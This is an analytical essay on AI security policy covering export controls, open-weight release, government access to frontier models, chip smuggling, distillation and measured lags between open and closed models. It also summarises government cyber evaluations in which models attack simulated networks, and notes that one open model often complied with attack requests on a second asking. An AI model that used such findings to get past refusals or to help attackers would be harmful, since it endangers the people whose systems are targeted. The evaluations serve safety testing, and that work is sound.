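In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that limits also do harm. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, thousands of applications would depend on the same ones, and a single flaw would expose them all. Computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s for this reason. Outside researchers would also lose the deep access they need to study safety. If the weights leaked anyway,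 a country that had relied on limits would have few other defences.

They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A government can require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, or pay researchers to find flaws in hospital software. Both measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

The two sides disagree most clearly about cyberattacks. Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), notes that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding some software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders can examine their own systems more closely than attackers can. Hendrycks and colleagues point to old infrastructure that nobody repairs. Both descriptions can be right. Hendrycks and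 colleagues accept that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser can be resilient, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They still disagree about whether anyone will repair the weak systems in time.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience may not be built, because it requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organisations to change how they work, whereas a president can restrict one AI company with a single order. Governments may therefore choose limits even if resilience would work better. This is also a problem for the resilience argument, since these defences protect people only if someone funds them.

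### A lead over rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues aim their controls at terrorists and small pariah states, but another argument for limits is that they can hold back rival states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) provides most of the premises. Only the United States and its allies can make the best chips for training frontier models, and many steps in the process have just one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list. Chips also go out of date too quickly to stockpile. The supplying countries can therefore slow a rival down, which gives them time to test their own models and prepare defences without rushing.

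Belfield wants to use this power for a bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, countries could buy advanced chips in large numbers if they regulated large training runs and let an international agency check that they did. A country that refused could not buy chips in those numbers until it complied. He acknowledges that some countries would resent this arrangement, as many resent the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

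The most serious objection is that controls give other countries a reason to manage without the supplier. Belfield writes that a country might smuggle chips, find ways to train models with fewer of them, or build its own chip industry. He answered in 2024 that smuggling was fairly small and that an independent industry was years if not decades away.

The harms of an export control on chips come later than its benefits. A supplier knows roughly what its foreign customers have bought and can threaten to stop deliveries, but it loses that knowledge and leverage once those customers have their own factories. Methods for training AI with fewer chips also spread, and they could help people the controls were never meant to affect. A control could therefore lengthen a country's lead for several years and shorten it afterwards.

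Rivals might also refuse to accept the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues expect any superpower that falls far behind to sabotage the leader's project, first by spying and tampering with training, and if necessary by attacking data centres. They think this threat will deter states from seeking a monopoly, and they call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. On this view, a modest lead may be useful but a very large one is dangerous. The theory rests on two questionable assumptions, that states can tell how far ahead a rival is and that they can sabotage its work without starting a war.

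The leading country must also use the time well. Export controls slow foreign competitors but not domestic ones, so a US company that is two years ahead of China may still rush a release because another US company is two weeks behind. An agreement with the rival country could reduce the pressure, but it might come late. Zelikow and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first nuclear arms agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

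### Weights that nobody can recall

People sometimes discover that a model is dangerous only after its release. A developer that hosts the model can then add a filter or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall published weights. A developer should therefore obtain independent tests before publishing weights, and withhold them if it cannot get those tests.

Zelikow and colleagues add that ordinary tests may understate the danger of an open-weight model. Users can strip out its safeguards, train it further on virology papers, or improve it with techniques developed after the tests. They want testers to try such modifications before release. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match an expert virologist. They think publishing such weights may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing them, because terrorists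 would get them too.

Holding weights back works only if nobody else publishes an equivalent model. If ten developers in three countries can build the model and one of them is willing to release it, the other nine only delay its spread by withholding theirs. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, warn that limits on the spread of AI become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such limits block useful applications along with harmful ones.

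Limits are also hard to enforce. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that to keep a capability scarce, governments would have to restrict paid access to capable models as well as open weights, and would end up deciding which models anyone may release. They ask supporters of limits to say in advance where they would stop, for example whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict the movement of researchers between countries. The proposed ban on expert virology models is a partial answer because it is limited to one capability, but someone would still have to measure that capability and persuade other countries to join.

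Nobody can recall a model's weights after they are published, which is a stronger argument for testing before publication than for a permanent ban. Zelikow and colleagues concede that restrictions can "mitigate proliferation, not prevent it".

### Seeing the threat first

The main security argument for government access is that a state cannot defend against what it has not seen. Zelikow and colleagues argue that enemies may train models on their own data, for uses that no company would sell a model for. Companies have no commercial reason to look for such uses, and they lack access to the intelligence that would show them where to look. The people who study a threat are also usually best placed to design a defence, as when vaccine researchers work with the pathogens they hope to stop. A government therefore needs its own testers and access to the most advanced models. Otherwise it may start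 work on a defence only after an attack reveals a new capability.

Zelikow and colleagues want governments not only to check products but also to work with companies to build models designed to do harm, so that they can learn what an enemy could achieve and what signs would reveal that it was trying. They call this a "morally challenging necessity". When they wrote, governments did not have the staff or computers for it.

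But officials may keep the flaws they find secret, in which case their knowledge does not help others protect themselves. The NSA developed EternalBlue, a way to break into Microsoft Windows, and reportedly used it for more than five years. A group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had patched the flaw a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed the patch, and in May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to disrupt about a third of NHS trusts in England.

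If a model found hundreds of flaws in a 30-day test, officials would have to decide whether to have each one fixed or keep it secret. The United States already makes such decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, an interagency procedure that includes intelligence agencies. AI weakens the case for secrecy because other people can find the same flaws once the model goes on sale or a rival trains one like it, which might cut the time a flaw stays secret from five years to five months.

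EternalBlue also illustrates the risk of theft, which critics of key recovery raised in the 1990s. A model that officials had trained to do harm would be among the worst things a government could lose. Zelikow and colleagues therefore want strict security rules for the testing. They cite the research organisation RAND, which defines five levels of protection for model weights and doubts that a company could reach the highest without substantial government help. According to Belfield, in 2024 no AI company had reached even the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Government access could therefore make theft less likely if officials helped companies with security and tested the model without taking a copy.

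### Who should decide about defence

Another argument for access is that elected governments should decide which risks to accept from AI and how to defend against them. These decisions affect everyone in a country, and voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. Governments need enough access to make these decisions well. Zelikow and colleagues apply the same reasoning to government testers, who they say should report the risks and leave democratic institutions to weigh them against the benefits.

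This argument is a good reason to let officials find out what a model can do, but its supporters sometimes claim that it justifies more. It does not show that the armed forces may use the model however they like, because a government's authority over defence does not normally oblige a company to sell its products on any terms. A legislature would have to impose that obligation through a separate law.

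Access also goes to agencies of the executive, which voters control only indirectly. Kapoor and Narayanan think an intervention needs stronger justification if it uses an executive order or an emergency declaration to bypass normal law-making. By that standard, appealing to democracy does little to justify an unpublished framework that officials worked out with companies.

Citizens may also need protection from the government that obtains the model. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, the policy analyst Dean Ball said that US officials generally need a warrant to tap a phone but can often acquire private data in other ways. Agencies have bought phone location records from commercial brokers, for example. Until recently, a shortage of people to read such records limited surveillance. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people full time to watch a population of 16 million. A capable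 model could read and connect the records for a tiny fraction of the cost, so a government with access to one could watch far more people without any change in the law.

This objection applies mainly to use access, since officials can test a model without anybody's phone records. A company that refuses to let its model be used for surveillance provides limited protection, since it may change its mind or lose the contract to a less scrupulous competitor. Courts and legislatures can set rules that bind every supplier.

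### Facts before rules

Winter and Bullock's case for information access in *Radical Optionality* does not depend on any particular threat. They assume that AI may transform society within about ten years, that nobody yet knows how best to govern it, and that competent institutions take a long time to build. If so, governments should gather information and hire experts now, before they decide what to restrict. They recommend reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost and the effect on companies to be very small.

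Opponents of non-proliferation can accept much of this. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to be more transparent and governments to have more technical expertise. They think both would be useful whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or a much more dangerous one.

Companies may reveal less, however, if what they report can be used against them. A developer that expects a bad test result to delay its product has a reason to test less thoroughly or write less down. Zelikow and colleagues suggest that official findings of catastrophic risk could expose even the biggest companies to ruinous lawsuits. They propose "safe harbours", rules that protect a company from some liability if it has followed agreed practices.

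Aviation offers another precedent. Since 1976, US pilots have been able to report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. A similar system would suit reports of mistakes at AI companies better than reports of capabilities, because an official who learns that a model can break into a power station may have to act on it.

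Close cooperation can also corrupt either side. A few companies have most of the expertise, so officials may come to see the risks as those companies do. An agency that defends its networks with a company's model will also hesitate to restrict that company, and Zelikow and colleagues accept that governments would have an interest in the profits of the firms they relied on. The government can also gain influence over companies. An article in Lawfare warned that when the standards for a government review are unclear, passing it may depend at least as much on good relations with officials as on safety. A company facing such a review has a strong reason not to criticise the government.

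Zelikow and colleagues would reduce these dangers by separating the people who assess threats from the people who regulate companies. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer several regulators to one, so that capturing any one of them would achieve less. Neither measure would help much if the president personally decided which companies to favour.

### State custody

Some people think the state should own the most advanced models. According to Winter and Bullock, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States would eventually need to ban private work on transformative AI and run a government project like the Manhattan Project. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested something similar.

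Government custody of a model would solve several of the problems above. The state can investigate its staff more thoroughly than a company can, and punish leaks more severely. Officials would not need to negotiate for access. They could also keep the model from the public for as long as defenders needed, without worrying that a domestic competitor would release a similar model first.

Hendrycks and colleagues object that rivals could easily spot the project's large site by satellite, and that China would have strong reasons to sabotage it before it succeeded. Putting the data centre underground could make construction take three to five times as long. Strict vetting would also exclude many of the best people, because Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies. Zelikow and colleagues doubt that governments could match private companies' money, staff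 and knowledge, and they advise against relying heavily on nationalisation or "blunt coercion".

Custody also makes abuse easier. An agency that wants to use a private model for surveillance must first persuade or compel a company that has its own lawyers and a reputation to protect. If the state holds the weights, the same chain of command controls both the model and the people who might misuse it.

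Belfield ranked a national project, a private project, and a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments on seven qualities, with 1 as the best.

| Quality | Private | National | US-led allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to start a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
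| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are Belfield's judgements. The national project comes first only for security against theft, and comes last for peace, rivalry and misuse. His preferred option, the allied partnership, comes last for feasibility. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, which he admits is notorious for delays and high costs.

The case for custody also depends on the state staying well ahead of other developers. If they could match its model within a few months, the government would have taken over an industry for a very short monopoly. A monopoly lasting years would be worth much more, but it would also give rivals the strongest reason to attack it.

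### Months of exposure

Toner's adaptation buffer suggests measuring access and limits in the same unit, months. Suppose a new model can find software flaws that earlier models missed. Defenders need P months to repair the affected systems, and early access lets them start A months before the model's release. Attackers obtain the same capability L months after the release, perhaps from an open-weight model.

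If the release is at month 0, defenders finish at month P − A and attackers start at month L. The systems are exposed in between:

exposure = P − (A + L), or zero if the result is negative

Suppose, with invented numbers, that repairs take nine months (P = 9) and begin one month before release (A = 1), while attacks begin four months after release (L = 4). Repairs end eight months after release, so the systems are exposed for four months. Government access can raise A, limits on proliferation can raise L, and resilience measures can lower P.

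| Case | P | A | L | Exposure (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Early access lasts three months | 9 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Limits delay attackers by two more months | 9 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Both changes together | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Defenders repair their systems in five months | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Officials test early, but repairs start only at release | 9 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

An extra month of early access reduces exposure as much as an extra month of delay for attackers. In this simple model, a government should therefore pursue whichever extra month takes fewer resources to gain, and it can pursue both.

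Government access adds nothing if nobody repairs the flaws it reveals. Officials might keep the flaws secret to use them for spying, or classify them so that the owners of the affected systems never hear about them. A is then zero in practice, whether the test lasts 30 days or 90. Access also helps only those who receive the model or the findings. A bank that is a trusted partner may get a month's head start while a hospital gets none. If the hospital needs 24 months to repair its systems, it is exposed for 20 months, and money for technical staff would help it far more than another month's notice.

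Limits do not reduce exposure if they cannot lengthen L. If a developer beyond the reach of the law publishes an equally capable model in month 4 anyway, exposure stays at four months and the restrictions have only drawbacks. They may even increase exposure by shutting out defenders. Suppose a limit delays attackers until month 6 but also prevents a foreign hospital from using the model until an open equivalent appears that month. The hospital then starts its repairs on the day the attacks begin and is exposed for the full nine months.

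Poor security can cancel the benefit of either approach. If criminals bypass the safeguards of a hosted model on the day of its release, L is zero and exposure rises from four months to eight. If thieves take the weights on the first day of a one-month government test, L is −1 and exposure is nine months, compared with five months with no early access and no theft.

The formula also suggests when to lift a limit. With P = 9 and A = 1, longer delays reduce exposure until L reaches eight months. After that the repairs are finished, and further delay keeps a useful model from customers without protecting these systems. This favours limits with an end date, like the temporary conditions in the 2020 satellite rule, as long as someone checks that the repairs are happening.

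In practice, repairs don't all finish on the same day, and a month with ten skilled attackers is less dangerous than a month with ten thousand. New models may also arrive before defenders have dealt with the previous one. If each model creates nine months of work for the same engineers and a new one appears every six months, the backlog keeps growing, and a single head start cannot clear it.

Defences against disease may take much longer to develop than software repairs. If a country needed 60 months to develop and distribute a vaccine, one month of early access and a four-month lag would still leave it exposed for 55 months. This makes a ban on publishing expert virology models easier to justify than a similar ban on models that find software flaws, provided other countries observe it. Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on the physical steps of an attack instead. An attacker who has instructions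 from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can tighten the screening of DNA orders before such a model exists.

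## Measurements: how fast AI capabilities spread under export controls

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number and is produced by the research non-profit Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150.0. By this measure, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-5 about eight and a half months after GPT-5's release.

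Most published lags are shorter because researchers usually start with the open model, find the earliest proprietary model that scored at least as high, and count the months between the two releases. By this method, Kimi K2.6 is about five months behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. The method favours the open model because it counts from a proprietary model that the open one hasn't quite matched.

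The time lag behind a matched model also indicates little about the distance to the best model available at the time. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used this lag to compare models on a different index. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 and matched a GPT model released 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

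### How long the lag is

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of three months, or about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026, it reported that the lag had averaged four months, or eight points, since January. The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate at which eight points take about seven months. The same data can therefore support a lag of four months or seven, depending on whether one counts the time between matching models or converts the gap in points into months at that rate.

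UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also Chinese and open-weight, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

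The institute also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new, so its lag on this test was probably longer than the headline range of four to seven months. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind, and the simulated networks had no defenders.

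| Who measured | What they compared | Lag | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 3 months | Non-profit, but OpenAI paid for one of its benchmarks |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, since January 2026 | 4 months | As above |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five subjects | About 8 months | Belongs to the department that runs the export controls |
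| DeepSeek, April 2026 | Its own model on benchmarks it chose | About 2 months, by CAISI's reading | Wants customers for the model |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months | Depends on developers of closed models for early access |

UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking seemed to be closing. Newer results make this less certain. The British and American institutes tested Moonshot's next model in July, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it "significantly below" the latest frontier models. Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because it considered the model so good at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October,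 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking.

A model that far behind can still be dangerous. Open-source developers often publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Open models are also cheap to run. UK AISI paid about $85 for one long network attack with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model refused only occasionally and usually complied when the testers asked again. If repairs take nine months and defenders get a one-month head start, a lag of four to seven months leaves systems exposed for one to four months.

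### Why benchmarks can mislead

DeepSeek's figures and CAISI's differ by six months for the same model. Developers decide which results to publish, and they can train on material that resembles well-known benchmarks. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and included some it had never published.

CAISI's method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty, the chance of success is

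p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The centre fits these numbers to all the results at once and converts them into a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

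A gap of this size may not be visible on an easy test. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model both solved 96% of one set of mathematics competition problems. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 71%, while CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score at 32%. A developer who publishes mainly results from easy tests can make the lag look very short without reporting anything false.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open models sometimes look strong but perform less well on unfamiliar problems. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the private benchmark results give his claim some independent support.

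Other errors make the gap look too wide. Researchers who want to keep their test questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a poorly configured service can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running DeepSeek's model on chips it rented and reproducing one of the developer's results. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its tools to get the most out of them, which a determined attacker would do.

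Release dates are also an imperfect measure of the US lead. If a US company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, its real lead is three months longer than the dates show. A Chinese company can hold back a model in the same way. Single scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, a difference equal to more than nine months of progress at the recent rate.

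### Smuggled chips

Chinese developers can get advanced chips despite the controls by having them smuggled in. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled goods. CNAS also favours stricter enforcement, and a high estimate would strengthen its case.

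Court cases are firmer evidence but cover far fewer chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China through a South-East Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion of them. If the charges are true, this one route may have accounted for a large share of the smuggling that CNAS estimated for a whole year.

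Malaysian customs officers intercepted at least five illicit shipments of advanced chips in 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed*. Seizure counts are hard to interpret because a country that finds more shipments may have more smuggling or better inspectors.

### Rented chips and the Megaspeed affair

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which US rules did not fully cover until November 2026. The most informative case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that became the subject of a scandal the same month.

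Megaspeed began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company and took its present name in 2023. It bought more than $4 billion of chips and equipment from Nvidia, according to trade records described in Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. US officials suspected that it was passing chips to China and that Alice Huang, who helped set it up, worked for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, resigned over reports about their relationship and returned 11 days later. China denies the spying claims, and Reuters could not verify them.

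On 23 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which develops Qwen. A week later Reuters described internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 (published by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier*, 2026). The records list US$13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware. In one entry, Apex pays a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems. Another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

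The total overstates the trade. The Standard's *Megaspeed's $13 billion in AI computing deals* explains that it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, and that Reuters could not establish which deals went through. Individual orders are more informative. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary recorded buying 2,362 servers with H100 chips for $578 million, or about $245,000 each. That is a typical price for a server with eight chips, so the order probably covered almost 19,000 H100s. Under the November rule, a data centre needs a licence once Chinese customers can use 758 H100s.

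The records do not contain the names of the people who finally used the computing power, or evidence that any hardware reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It claimed in 2025 that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no violations, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*. It hired a US law firm to count its chips in November 2026, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Alibaba also denies diverting chips.

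If both companies are telling the truth, the affair exposes a bigger weakness in the controls than smuggling would. Customs officers can seize a smuggled chip, but a Chinese developer that rented 19,000 H100s in Malaysia could have trained a very capable model on them and might have broken no law. BIS, however, now claims that some of these arrangements have been illegal since 2023.

### Training on a rival's answers

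A developer can also save computing power through distillation, in which it sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month. In July, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by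 a wide margin*.

Outsiders can't check these accusations, because only Anthropic has the account records. The company also competes with the firms it accused and supports chip controls. It argued that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent of American technology than it is, which helps it defend the controls against claims that they have failed.

Even if the numbers are right, they do not measure how much the copying helped. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. If each of its 150,000 exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would add up to about 0.002% of that. Such a small set could still be valuable if it taught the model to reason through problems or judge answers, but it could not supply most of the model's knowledge. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are more likely to have made a real difference.

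Some of the progress also has a simpler explanation. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says such a small model can match the leading public American ones because Z.ai is very good at its job and has worked on its models since 2021. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does worse at hacking than at other tasks. That would make sense if Claude refused to write attacks, since a model trained on Claude's answers would then have no attacks to learn from.

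### What scarcity did to developers

Chinese developers have complained for years about limited access to chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to having done less training than its American rivals. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers used up most of its computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. These developers have reasons to blame chips for a disappointing model, but they also risked losing customers by admitting weaknesses publicly.

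The clearest sign of adaptation is DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. The company trained it on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia designed for China with slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek's engineers set aside part of each chip to manage traffic between chips, so the rest spent less time waiting. They also designed the model so that only a small part of it runs for each word. DeepSeek published its methods, so developers everywhere could use them.

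DeepSeek's efficiency may not be a result of the controls. American companies also want to train models cheaply, and a small company would have had to economise without the controls because it could not have afforded as many chips as OpenAI. DeepSeek's work on slow connections is a better example of the controls' effect, since it would have had little reason to do that work with ordinary H100s.

The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers they might not have won otherwise. Their supply was still limited in 2025, when the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending the controls, so he had a reason to choose a low figure. Huawei's chips also had quality problems. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on them, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training while keeping Huawei's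 for running the finished model. Running models takes up a growing share of computing power, so Huawei chips used only for that can still free many Nvidia chips for training.

US companies lost sales because of export controls. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to the controls. The suppliers lost about 2.5% of their market value on average, or some $130 billion in total, and did not replace the lost customers elsewhere. Most of these controls were unrelated to AI, so the study is only a rough guide to the effects of the chip rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 when it suddenly needed a licence to sell one of its chips in China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that its share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. Nvidia has the most to gain from looser rules, however,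 and its total sales kept growing because of demand from other buyers.

### How efficiency shortens a lead

Developers need less computing power every year to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 took about a fifth of the compute of GPT-4, yet the newer model scored 20 points higher on Epoch's index. A developer with few chips can therefore reach today's frontier later, when doing so takes less compute.

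Suppose the best model today took an amount of compute C, and a rival can afford only C/k. If the compute required falls by a factor f each year, then after t years the same ability takes C/f^t. The rival catches up when f^t = k, which gives

t = ln k / ln f

The table shows t in years for three values of each number.

| Rival's share of frontier compute | f = 3 | f = 6 | f = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
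| One tenth (k = 10) | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| One hundredth (k = 100) | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| One two-hundredth (k = 200) | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

f matters much more than k, and nobody knows it well. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, mostly at Epoch AI, which found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. Their uncertainty range of five to 14 months corresponds to an f between 1.8 and 5.3. Later work by Ho and others, based on scores across many benchmarks, put f at roughly 6. The figure of 60 comes from a December 2025 LessWrong post by Aaron Scher, who described it as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. His figure measures how fast later developers catch up, so it includes help from better training data and from the answers of stronger models. Other researchers have found that some of the largest efficiency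 gains appear only at large scale, in which case a rival with few chips would benefit less than the formula assumes.

Real models have caught up faster than the formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, about 86 times fewer. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher and came out less than seven months after Grok 4, while the formula predicts a lag of about four years at f = 3 and 13 months even at f = 60. However, Epoch AI labels its Grok 4 figure speculative, and xAI may have used its chips less efficiently than other companies. The comparison with GPT-5 is less extreme. Kimi K2.5 used about 11 times less compute than GPT-5 and came within two points of its score just under six months later, while the formula predicts seven months at f = 60 and over two years at f = 3.

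The formula also implies that a chip control that halves a rival's compute delays it by ln 2 / ln f years. That is between seven and eight months at f = 3, between four and five at f = 6, and two at f = 60. These are delays in reaching today's frontier, which will have moved by then, and they assume that the rival's compute stays constant. If its compute doubles every year and f is 3, the rival reaches that frontier as fast as it would with constant compute and f = 6.

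Epoch AI has also found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, sooner than the couple of years Toner suggested.

### The lag without controls

The chip controls began in October 2022, five months before GPT-4, so researchers have almost no measurements of the lag without them.

The lag between closed models and their open counterparts got shorter as the export rules became stricter. An open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, while DeepSeek-R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model after four months, though without fully catching up. Critics can cite this as evidence that the controls failed, but the change partly reflects which companies decided to publish their weights. The model that matched GPT-4 was Llama, from Meta, an American company that could buy all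 the chips it wanted. Reasoning models may also have been easier to reproduce, and Chinese companies trained some of their models on chips they had bought before the rules tightened.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, five points below an open model that Alibaba had released less than two weeks earlier. OpenAI had far more chips than Alibaba, but it chose to publish a small model and sell its better ones. How far open models lag therefore depends on what companies are willing to publish as well as on what they can build.

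The November 2026 rule may provide better evidence, because it could take away a large amount of rented computing power within a few months. If Chinese models fall further behind during 2027, the rule will be one possible cause. Researchers would still need to know how many chips each company lost, and the Megaspeed records show that this is hard to find out even from a supplier's own files.

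## Controlled tests: what governments learned when they were given access

In April 2026 UK AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected partners, could take over a simulated company network. The simulation, called The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack, and the institute later used it to compare open-weight models. The model started with a connection to the network and had to explore it and break into one machine after another until it controlled the whole network. It had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

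UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, which it did three times. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that in May a newer version finished six times out of ten. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The April version had failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office systems, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

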